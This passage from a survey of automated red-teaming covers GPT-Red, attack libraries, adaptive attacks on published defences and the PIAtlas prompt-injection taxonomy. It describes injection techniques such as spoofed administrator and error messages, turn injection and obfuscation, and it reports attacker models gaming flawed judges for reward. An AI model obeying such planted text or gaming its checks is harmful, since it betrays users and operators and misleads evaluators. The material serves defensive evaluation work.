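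GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human red teamers in 13%, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human red teamers when it had to write one attack without trying it out, and much better when it could practise on the target. Practice therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's advantage. Training accounts for some of the rest, because GPT-Red still beat GPT-5.5 when both used the same number of practice runs.

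Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it wouldn't produce. The test couldn't measure that ability, because each scenario came with a goal and a place to put the attack.

They also compared the two models on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. The attackers could choose the order of the tasks and use what they learned on one task in later ones. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red continued to find attacks on the harder ones.

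The most realistic test was on a vending machine in OpenAI's office. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs ran the machine. It chatted with customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then achieved all three of its goals on the real system. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack made a message look like it came from a trusted administrator. An outsider would have had to build the simulation first, but someone who knew which model the agent ran on could probably have made a rough one.

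### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and attacks from its forerunners to train each production model from GPT-5.2 onwards. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol fails one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Resistance to attacks with a fake chain of thought rose the most, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. Help Net Security reports that the new model scored as well as before on capability tests and was no more likely to refuse harmless requests.

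GPT-5.6's failure rate varies greatly from test to test:

| Test | How often GPT-5.6 failed |
| --- | --- |
| Human attacks from the 2025 challenge | 0%, after a person corrected one grading error |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red writing new attacks for the 2025 challenge scenarios | Under 4% |
| Fake chain of thought | 4.1% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain kept out of training | From 11% to almost 50% |

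The last row is the hardest test partly because of how Wallace and colleagues set it up. They sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of training. Some of the failures may be grading errors or ambiguous cases, which they say can prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, GPT-5.6 resists familiar kinds of attack far better than the hardest attacks kept out of its training.

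The 0% result for human attacks is weaker evidence than the result of under 4% for GPT-Red. People wrote the human attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, and nobody revised them in response to its replies, whereas GPT-Red could practise on GPT-5.6. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the improvement may be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use. A fairer check would use an equally strong attacker that was not involved in the training. In one respect these tests are harder on the model than real use, because they leave out the other safeguards that surround it in a product.

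### Rewarding new techniques

Google DeepMind tries to prevent narrowing by changing the reward. According to Damianakis and Psounis's account of *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of the Gemini 4 models, the company's red-teaming system earns rewards for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the target, but not for rewording an old technique.

The same account gives an example of an ordinary search missing effective attacks. Google let an adaptive attacker make 150 attempts in each scenario against an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which resisted the attacks in 60% of the scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, which disguises planted text as a separate turn in the conversation (such as a new message from the user), the model resisted in only 36%.

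The restricted attacker therefore broke 64% of the scenarios and the general one 40%. If the two were otherwise alike, the general attacker could have done at least as well by using turn injection every time, but it evidently used too many of its attempts on other things. This gives a company testing its own assistant a reason to run several searches that each concentrate on one technique, even after a general search.

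A reward for novelty requires a definition of what counts as new. Many researchers turn each attack into a vector, as ATTACK-BERT does with the steps of an attack tree, and reward attacks whose vectors are far apart. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which attackers raised this score just by changing capital letters and adding irrelevant opening words. Google's focus on technique should be harder to cheat. However, Google hasn't published its list of techniques or the share its system has covered, so outsiders can't check how well the reward works.

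### A smaller attacker and unfamiliar goals

Few companies can afford a training run like GPT-Red's. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller attacker at NVIDIA, based on the open model Qwen3-8B. They wanted to know whether it could pursue goals it had not been trained on.

They chose 15 goals for training, mostly kinds of offensive text such as insults and threats, and six for testing, such as malware and code that refers to nonexistent software packages. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a list of criteria for success. The attacker received an example and a disguise, wrote an attack, and sent it to the target. A judge model then applied the criteria. A successful attack scored 1, an unsuccessful one scored 0, and output too badly formatted to contain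 an attack scored -0.2.

The attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the training goals and from 21% to 29% on the unseen goals. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because a judge model scored the training goals and fixed programs called detectors scored the unseen ones. But only part of what the attacker had learned transferred to the unseen goals. For some of them, performance peaked early and then declined with further training, a sign that the attacker was becoming too specialised.

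A version of the attacker trained against a different target reached 38% on the unseen goals. Padmakumar and colleagues hadn't ranked it first, because they chose the best version by its results on the familiar goals. A company picking an attacker has the same difficulty, since the one with the best record on known problems may not be the best at finding unknown ones.

The trained model's successful attacks were, on average, slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In some runs, this improved both variety and success on unseen goals. In others, the training collapsed and produced a very poor attacker.

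### When the judge is wrong

A search finds the attacks its judge rewards, so a flaw in the judge affects which attacks it finds as well as the score. For example, one of GPT-Red's direct-injection tasks has a rule against emojis, symbols and pictograms. An attacker model found that it could ask for a reply in Chinese. The defender complied, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. The attacker got its reward, though it is debatable whether the defender did anything wrong. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases, and one of their benchmarks for GPT-5.6 consists of them.

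Padmakumar and colleagues had similar trouble when they trained attackers on one goal at a time and used a single detector as the judge. The attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often. Their malware detector checks for program code in the reply, so it counted an attack as a success when the target wrote a basic network monitoring script with warnings about permission. Another detector checks for a type of image link that could carry private data out of a conversation. It counted an attack as a success even though the target's link contained a placeholder instead of a home address and so could not leak any data. They saw few such problems when a judge model applied different criteria for each of many goals.

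Errors in the other direction are harder to notice. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that a detector can miss a success that takes an unexpected form. In a search, this does lasting damage because the attacker learns to avoid attacks that earn no reward. If the email assistant's judge checked only for attached files, an attacker that pasted the budget into the body of a message would score zero and gradually stop trying that method. The team would then have a long record of failed attempts, even though the leak was still open.

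A related error occurred before the search started. When the larger model wrote the instructions for some of the unseen goals, it changed the goals so much that the attacker was pursuing something the detector didn't measure. The success rate was 0% both before and after training, which on its own could have looked like perfect resistance.

### What the assumed access leaves out

GPT-Red can find only the attacks that its set-up allows. Each round gives it a goal and one place to put text that the defender will read. With the email assistant, it might become very good at writing a single hostile email. It wouldn't find an attack split between an email and a calendar invitation, each harmless by itself, because it can change only one tool response. It also wouldn't discover that file names are another way in unless someone had already made them a place for attacks. GPT-Red therefore improves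 the estimate for an existing leaf of the attack tree. Adding branches requires a tool like ASPIRE, whose individual attacks may be weaker.

Assumptions about access can also leave gaps in the defence. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the results of its tools, early versions became more likely to follow instructions in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. If the email assistant had the same flaw, it might ignore a hostile email in the inbox but follow the same instructions when the employee pasted them into a question. A search limited to the inbox would show an improvement and miss this flaw.

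Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has also had less training on images, on conversations in which the attacker builds up to a request over several messages, and on jailbreaks. They plan to extend its training in all three areas. On a smaller scale, a company can vary its assumptions by running the same search with different access for the attacker. For example, letting the attacker control two emails may reveal new routes, and hiding the employee's request from the attacker gives a better idea of what an outsider could do.

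## Libraries of attack examples and their uses

Few companies have an attacker like GPT-Red, but anyone can download attacks that others have already found. An attack library is a stored collection of concrete attacks, or of programs that generate them. A technique catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS describes kinds of attack but contains nothing to send to a model. A company can run a library against its email assistant overnight and repeat the run whenever the model changes. But developers can also train a model against the same library, so the model may resist every attack in it and still fail against a slightly different one.

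### Libraries for image models

The oldest libraries are for image classifiers. They mostly contain programs, because an adversarial example made from one photo usually doesn't work on the next. The program starts with a photo that the model classifies correctly and changes each pixel by no more than a stated amount, ε. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

new pixel = old pixel + ε × sign(gradient).

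The gradient's sign is +1 if brightening that pixel is expected to raise the model's error and −1 if it is expected to lower it. Suppose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), ε is 0.03, and three pixels have the values 0.50, 0.20 and 0.90. If their signs are +1, −1 and +1, the new values are 0.53, 0.17 and 0.93. A person would hardly notice, but thousands of such changes can change the model's answer from "cat" to "dog".

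Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit. Both methods need the model's weights, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) also describes attacks that use only the model's answers.

The limit makes the result meaningful, because without it the program could repaint the cat as a dog, and the model would be right to change its answer. Users of CleverHans, one of the earliest libraries, are therefore asked to report the attack, its settings and the library's version. The sample report in the library's instructions, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, gives an accuracy of 71.3% when FGSM can change each pixel by up to 0.3.

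Foolbox is a similar library that can also search for the smallest change that fools a model. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which began at IBM, has more than 55 attacks, according to Cankurt's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*. Some tamper with training data or copy a model instead of fooling it.

High accuracy on a benchmark run with the CleverHans library does not guarantee that a model is robust, although *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* said that it "corresponds to a robust model". Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, reduces the risk of a weak test by running four different attacks with no settings to tune. It counts a model as robust on an image only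 if all four fail.

### Libraries for language models

Text has no agreed equivalent of ε, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Libraries for language models therefore store requests, attack texts or whole test environments.

AdvBench is a list of harmful instructions that a model should refuse. *HarmBench* adds a standard way to run and score attacks, and compares 18 red-teaming methods on 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours and stores jailbreak prompts so that others can replay them. A list of requests is hardly an attack by itself, because refusing everything in AdvBench shows only that a model refuses harmful requests made openly.

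Scanners combine many small libraries in one program. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* has more than 190 probes. Each probe sends prompts meant to cause a particular failure, and detectors check the replies for that failure. By default, it collects five replies to each prompt. Microsoft's *PyRIT* is a toolkit for repeatable scans, attacks that span several messages, and human-led testing. Both now include adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones.

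Agent environments are the closest match for the email assistant because they supply an inbox, tools and tasks along with the attack. AgentDojo pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal, and a program then inspects the simulated environment to see whether the attacker achieved that goal. Its stored attacks are templates with a slot for the goal. IPI Arena has 41 self-contained scenarios that grew out of a public competition. Damianakis and Psounis used both in late 2026.

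Some of the other libraries get little maintenance. Ecosyste.ms last checked CleverHans in 2025 and found no changes in the previous year. It dates JailbreakBench's last change to April 2025. *Expanding HarmBench* (racinkc1, 2025) reports that HarmBench's makers had no plans for a follow-up. ART's version 1.20.1 dates from July 2025, according to Cankurt, and has a security flaw that lets a malicious model file run code on the tester's computer (Debian, *CVE-2026-31229*). The scanners are better maintained, with garak at version 0.18.0 and PyRIT at 1.2.1 in December 2026.

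Lack of maintenance matters less for a library of image attacks than for a list of jailbreaks, because a ten-year-old gradient program still generates new examples for each new model, while stored prompts don't change.

### Regression tests

A regression test checks whether an update has brought back an old fault or caused a new one. If an attack that used to fail on the email assistant now works, the company has definite evidence of a problem and can delay the update. If every attack still fails, and the assistant can still do the employee's task, the company knows only that these attacks haven't started working again.

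Updates sometimes make a model easier to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that two stored attack methods, one using tree search and the other persuasion, succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

A comparison between models is fair only if everything else stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a change in the scoring procedure that moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In one case, the testers asked for harmful content several times without using a jailbreak. The success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when a language model judged the answers.

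Garak's *FAQ* answers "No" to the question of whether the scanner's results have scientific validity. A higher pass rate is better, but scores from different probes can't be compared, so the company can't tell which weakness is worse from a pass rate of 90% on one probe and 70% on another. A fall from 90% to 70% on the same probe is a reason to investigate.

garak also reports a relative score, which garak's *Calibration* explains:

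Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate of the reference models) / standard deviation.

The reference models have to be fairly recent, but replacing them makes old and new runs harder to compare. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of a probe's tests both before and after an update. If the reference average rises from 85% to 95% between the two runs and the standard deviation stays at 5 points, Z falls from +1 to −1 even though the assistant's pass rate hasn't changed. A regression test should therefore use the raw pass rate or keep the reference models fixed.

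### Attacks from another model

A company that can't run GCG on the model it rents can run it on an open model and try the resulting strings on the rented one. Dheekonda and colleagues note that such strings can work across families of models. A string that works is strong evidence of a practical weakness, since an outsider could have produced it without any access to the company's assistant. If the strings fail, that is only weak evidence that the assistant is safe, because the attack may depend on some quirk of the open model.

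The same applies to attacks replayed against a system with an added defence. Damianakis and Psounis took attacks that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed each one once, unchanged, with one of three defences in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% worked again. This is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. Some attacks may also have failed by chance, because each had needed to work only once on the undefended agent. The defences also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 18 to 32 percentage points, so part of the apparent safety may have come from the agent doing less.

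### Starting points for a search

An adaptive search can begin with a stored attack and rewrite it. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark's own template succeeded on the first attempt in 10.4% of scenarios against the open model Qwen3.6-35B. A search that kept rewriting the template succeeded in 67.0% within 529 attempts, compared with 42.9% in the same number of attempts for a search that started from a list of techniques instead.

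A good template therefore saves a lot of work, but it also keeps the search close to the template's own techniques. Of the successful attacks developed from the AgentDojo template, 99% still used one of them. The template was less useful on IPI Arena. Reused unchanged, it succeeded in none of the 41 scenarios. The search that rewrote it succeeded in 12, compared with 14 for the search that started from scratch.

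A high success rate after such a search shows that the assistant is vulnerable to an attack similar to the stored one. If the search fails, the company should repeat it from a very different starting point before drawing conclusions about the assistant.

### Training on stored attacks

Developers can also train a model on the attacks in a library so that it learns to ignore them. It is hard to tell whether the model has learned to ignore attacks in general or only those examples. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem and is the source of the experiment in which training on clustered attacks made attacks from one unfamiliar family succeed more often.

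They started with a set of fixed injection templates. To these they added attacks from RL-Hammer, an attacker that learns by reinforcement, which had practised on the small open model Qwen3-4B. The added attacks clustered around two of AgentDojo's templates. One presents the injection as an important message, and the other makes use of knowledge about the agent's tools. He, Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B to resist the whole collection, with these results on AgentDojo:

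| Measure | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success of the unfamiliar InjecAgent attacks | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| Average success of unfamiliar fixed attacks | 33.3% | 19.6% |
| Success of an adaptive search | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed with no attack | 61.9% | 49.5% |

The first row, which Damianakis and Psounis cite, covers only one family of attacks. Unfamiliar attacks became less successful on average, and so did the adaptive search. The training helped more than the cited figure suggests, but it left a gap that a developer looking only at the average would have missed. The training also made the model worse at ordinary work.

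The experiment doesn't prove that the clustering caused the rise, because it compares against the model before any of this training, and the fixed templates in the training set could also have contributed. He, Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by rewarding the attacker for strategies that earlier attacks didn't account for. They divided each attacker's run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each. Without the reward, the success rate of another unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 20% against the first defender to 25% against the last. With the reward, it fell from 50% to 20%. These trends support the explanation, but the final defenders from the two runs differed by only five points, and the run with the reward started with a much higher attack success rate.

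Their complete method combines this variety with training the model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. It kept the success rates of six kinds of adaptive attack below 10% on two small models. Much of this resistance seems to come from the checking. When they added it to the narrower training, the average success rate of unfamiliar fixed attacks fell from 19.6% to 4.2%.

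Once developers have trained a model on a library of attacks, a high pass rate on that library shows mainly that the training worked on those examples. They need to keep whole families of attacks out of training to test whether it also works against other kinds of attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, provide the strongest evidence against relying on stored attacks. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work from four families:

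- gradient methods like GCG
- an attacker model that learns by reinforcement
- a search in which a language model rewrites the most promising attacks
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could study the defence. When attacking a filter, for example, the search had access to the filter's confidence score. They also checked every successful attack by hand, in case it had only fooled the scoring program.

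Most of the defences gave way more than 90% of the time:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of an adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
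| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter text with a separate detector | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original tests where they could. The clearest result is for MetaSecAlign, whose developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The adaptive search reached 96% in the same environment. The 2% figure may well have been accurate, but it covered only a few attack templates.

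The 96% doesn't predict what would happen to a company using the defence, because few outsiders could watch the assistant respond and revise their text so many times. On a selected group of scenarios, people succeeded in every case and the automated search succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined efforts of hundreds of people with one program.

He, Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap when they tested seven defences and an undefended model, all running on Qwen3-4B. On average, the best fixed attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. They tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the gap may come from easier cases.

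Nasr and colleagues compare training on stored attacks with early work on image models, where training against a fixed set of altered images failed quickly. Training worked better when a program made new adversarial examples against the current model at every step. GPT-Red and its defenders follow much the same principle.

### How a library ages

A library can lose its value even if nobody trains on it directly. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark score, so over time the chosen versions suit the benchmark. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes "bench-maxxing", in which developers train a model on the format of a benchmark and its test environment. The paper hypothesizes that this could raise scores even if the model never sees the questions. The risk grows as people publish more material about a benchmark.

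Newer models also resist old attacks because safety training in general has improved. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 jailbreak methods on 12 models and found that success rates mostly fell from older models to newer ones. But some smaller models had low rates because they couldn't follow the jailbreaks' complicated instructions. If a company replaced such a model with a more capable one, the old attacks might start working.

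The study of Claude models shows how little testers can learn from an old library. About 50,000 attempts with fixed templates succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 times against Fable 5 (0.04%). The adaptive tree search succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 5.02% against Fable 5. A company that ran only 500 of the fixed attacks would expect less than one success against either model, so it would probably see two nearly perfect scores and not learn which model was safer.

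Tests can stay in use long after this happens. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* gives the example of data sets for detecting network intruders, which researchers used for over a decade although they were obsolete within two years.

Adding new attacks is the obvious remedy, and it has become much easier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models read a paper about a jailbreak, write the code for it and check the result. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Their success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above those in the original papers, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average. The typical difference in either direction was 5.7 points. One rebuilt attack's success rate was 16 points below the published figure, so a company that tested its model with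 that version would have overestimated the model's resistance.

The system can add only published attacks, which may not suit the newest models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore tries several documented settings of each attack on a separate set of prompts and keeps the ones that work best. The paper acknowledges that this could be unfair to any model used for the selection, because the chosen settings suit that model in particular.

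### What fixed attacks are still good for

A library is still useful because it is cheap, doesn't need a skilled attacker, and lets another team repeat the test. An adaptive attacker sends different texts to every model, so if the attacker's success rate rises after an update, the model may have become weaker or the attacker may have been luckier. With a fixed set, the company can look up the exact attack email that failed last month and works today, and an engineer can start with that email.

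Fixed attacks also sometimes do nearly as well as adaptive ones. When Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 97 AgentDojo scenarios, the stored template alone succeeded in four, and the best adaptive attacker succeeded in six. The template was strong and written for that benchmark, so an old list of jailbreaks probably wouldn't have done as well. But the result shows that a resistant model can still fail against text that anyone could download, which an attacker with little skill would try first.

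For the email assistant, the most valuable entries are probably the attacks that once worked on it, since they test faults it is known to have had. The company could keep one set of attacks unchanged to compare versions of the model, and add new attacks to another set every month. It should also keep some attacks away from whoever trains the model or adjusts its instructions. If the assistant does much better on the attacks those people have seen than on similar ones they haven't, it has probably learned to resist those specific attacks rather than attacks of that kind.

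## Measuring coverage against a catalogue of techniques

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often attacks succeed, but not how many different techniques work. Suppose two attackers each get the confidential budget from the company's email assistant in 60 of 100 test scenarios, so both have an ASR of 60%. The first attacker always poses as the finance director. The second does that in 20 of its successful attacks, fakes an error message in 20, and writes in a foreign language in 20. If the company makes the assistant distrust anyone who claims to be the finance director, it may stop all of the first attacker's successful attacks but only a third of the second's.

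Technique coverage measures this variety:

technique coverage = (techniques with at least one successful attack) / (techniques in the catalogue).

Damianakis and Psounis designed their attacker, AutoPI, to raise this figure and report it next to the ASR. (ASPIRE's count of distinct triples serves much the same purpose, but without a fixed catalogue to divide by.)

### The weakest-class argument

Damianakis and Psounis argue that breadth is part of robustness, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. They group techniques into classes and define R_c as the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best possible attacker limited to class c. The target's overall robustness is the lowest R_c. A tester who tries only some of the classes takes the minimum of fewer numbers, which can't be lower than the true minimum, so leaving classes out can only make the target look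 more robust than it is.

In an invented example, the email assistant resists attack in 95% of scenarios when attackers claim authority, 90% when they disguise the text, and 40% when they fake messages from its tools. A test that left out fake tool messages would give a worst-case score of 90%, but an attacker who used them would succeed in 60% of scenarios.

Even the lowest R_c overstates robustness, because a real attacker can use different classes of technique in different scenarios. Suppose that, out of ten scenarios, fake tool messages break the assistant in scenarios 1 to 6 and disguised text breaks it only in scenario 7. The lowest R_c is then 40%, but the assistant survives only 30% of scenarios against an attacker who uses both.

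The argument also assumes the best possible attacker in every class, which no test has. A weak attacker in any class makes R_c too high, just as omitting the class would. Google's general attacker, for example, underused turn injection.

### The six classes of PIAtlas

Coverage needs a catalogue to measure against. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, present one called PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how the attacker builds the text. They started by holding the attacker's request fixed, for example that an email assistant should send some meeting notes to an outside address, and asked which other parts of the planted text the attacker could change. They came up with six, and each became a class:

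| Class | What the attacker changes | Example for the email assistant | Techniques (sub-techniques) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The email adds a step to the employee's task | 7 (26) |
| Structural spoofing | Where the text seems to come from | The email imitates an error message from the mail tool | 5 (14) |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read | The instruction is in code or another language | 8 (29) |
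| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The sender claims the finance director's approval | 7 (32) |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The email presents the request as part of a game | 4 (13) |
| Output coercion | The form of the reply | The email demands a fixed reply that leaves no room for refusal | 3 (18) |

AutoPI uses 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, and AutoPI adds one for a technique that had none. One email can belong to several classes at once.

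Damianakis and Psounis call the six classes a working approximation. They would add a seventh for attacks that work through another part of the text, recur in at least three independent sources and need a different kind of defence. To test the six classes, they compared them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier classifications of attacks. About half the categories fitted at least one class, and the rest described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. This suggests that the six classes cover published attacks, but the test can't reveal a class that nobody has described, and the people who drew up the classes also decided what fitted them.

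The catalogue leaves out delivery, which is how the text reaches the model. An instruction in an invisible part of a web page counts the same as one in plain view. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed attacks on real products and found that many combined ordinary text with a clever delivery method. A company could therefore test all 34 techniques in the body of an email and still miss an attack that arrives in a file name.

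PIAtlas is already useful for showing what existing tests omit. Damianakis and Psounis used a language model to label 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. Four benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences for agents, including AgentDojo, covered only two to four of the six classes, and none of the four contained any scenario framing. They also labelled 4,000 attacks from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust to its defences:

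| Class | Share of benchmark templates | Share of competition attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |

The competition figures include every attack people tried, and only about 2% of the distinct attacks in the full data achieved their goal. Participants probably used some of the obfuscation to get past the detectors. But a company whose assistant sits behind a detector should expect real attackers to do the same, and most of the benchmarks would hardly test for it.

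### How AutoPI works through the catalogue

The search that started from a list of techniques in the previous section was AutoPI working through PIAtlas. For each scenario, it does the following:

1. It tries a fixed template, if there is one.
2. An attacker model writes one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. It sees the sub-technique's definition and usually an example, along with the user's request, the attacker's goal and the document that will contain the injection.
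3. After each of these attacks fails, AutoPI makes three more attempts with the same sub-technique. A judge model reads what the agent did and gives a reason for the failure, for example that the agent treated the text as data. The attacker model uses this to write the next version.

This gives at most 1 + 132 + (3 × 132) = 529 attempts per scenario. AutoPI stops at the first success.

In one AgentDojo scenario, the user asks the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The attacker wants the agent to send Alice a phishing link. AutoPI got the agent to do this on the seventh attempt by planting a line in the article that looked like an error message. The line stated that the summary was blocked and gave sending the link as the alternative.

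Like GPT-Red, AutoPI has more information than an outsider would. Damianakis and Psounis gave it this information to find out whether any technique works at all.

### Results on two models

They compared AutoPI with three other recent attackers on AgentDojo. Climbing the Hill learns by reinforcement, PIMiner builds up a library of strategies before the attack, and AutoDojo uses a language model to improve its injections. The target was the open model Qwen3.6-35B:

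| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed template | 10.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% (easier scenarios only) | 5 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoPI, whole catalogue | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the template | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Both AutoPI runs together | 70.6% | 6 | 32 | 84 |

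AutoPI's run through the catalogue succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, or 91%, while none of the other three attackers got past 65%. The paper also says that AutoPI breaks more than 70% of the scenarios, but that figure adds together two separate runs. The run with the wide coverage broke 42.9%, about half as many as Climbing the Hill. (The success rates allow each attacker about the same computing power, except AutoDojo, which used roughly three times its share. The coverage figures come from longer runs of the other three.)

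Climbing the Hill shows that a very successful attacker can use a narrow range of techniques. More than 99% of the attacker's successful attacks claimed some kind of authority, and 95% argued that the agent was obliged to act.

Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break. AutoPI's run through the catalogue broke only six of a sample of 97 scenarios, with nine techniques from five classes. Climbing the Hill broke five with seven techniques from four classes, PIMiner broke five with four techniques from two classes, and AutoDojo broke four of the 57 it could run, with a single technique. The paper describes this as 25% to 400% higher class coverage for AutoPI, but those percentages make a small difference sound large, since AutoPI covered five classes and the others covered four, two and one.

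Even AutoPI's nine techniques come from very little evidence. Four of its six successful attacks used the same fixed template, which combines five of the techniques. The other four techniques came from the remaining two attacks.

### Techniques tried and techniques broken

An attacker that succeeds with nine of 34 techniques has a coverage of 26%. That is good news for a company deciding whether to use Haiku 5.5, but it looks like a poor result to someone evaluating the attacker. The formula counts only successes, so a low figure can mean that the target resisted almost everything or that the attacker made few attempts.

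The company should therefore track the share of the catalogue it has tried separately from the share that worked. Suppose it tests one version of its assistant with all 34 techniques and another with only ten, and three succeed each time. Technique coverage is 9% (3 of 34) for both versions, but 24 techniques remain untested on the second.

AutoPI ran the Haiku 5.5 agent about 44,500 times. In the 91 scenarios it failed to break, it tried every technique in the catalogue. This is fairly strong evidence that Haiku 5.5 resists this attacker, but the 26% figure does not reflect it at all.

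Testers can establish what has worked more easily than what an attacker has tried, because a model asked for one technique may write another. Only 73% of AutoPI's successful catalogue attacks on Qwen3.6-35B contained the sub-technique that the attacker model had been asked for, and Damianakis and Psounis don't report the figure for failed attacks. On the IPI Arena benchmark, the attacker model produced no usable text in 24% of its first attempts at each sub-technique, because it refused to help with some of the goals. AutoPI also only imitates the gibberish strings that a method like GCG finds by optimisation, so its failures with that technique are very weak evidence that optimised strings would fail too.

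The order of techniques also matters because AutoPI stops at the first success. It tries techniques near the end of its list, including most kinds of obfuscation, only on scenarios that every earlier technique failed to break. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that this makes AutoPI's coverage too low. A company that cares more about breadth than cost can let AutoPI continue through the whole list after a success.

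AutoPI went through the entire catalogue but failed to find three weaknesses in Qwen3.6-35B. It never succeeded with emotional appeals, rewording the instruction or splitting it into fragments, although at least one other attacker succeeded with each of these. Between them, the attackers got all 34 techniques to work.

The company can record failures for each technique as it would for a leaf of the attack tree, for example "Emotional appeal: no success in 400 delivered attempts".

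### An attacker and a yardstick from the same catalogue

AutoPI takes its ideas from PIAtlas, the same catalogue that Damianakis and Psounis use to measure the variety of its attacks. The comparison could favour AutoPI, because an attacker would get no credit for good ideas from outside the catalogue. Damianakis and Psounis made several checks for this bias.

Three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 labelled every attacker's successful texts without being told who wrote each text or which technique was intended. A technique counted if at least two runs found it, or all three in the case of Haiku 5.5. This stops AutoPI from getting credit for techniques that were intended but didn't appear in its texts.

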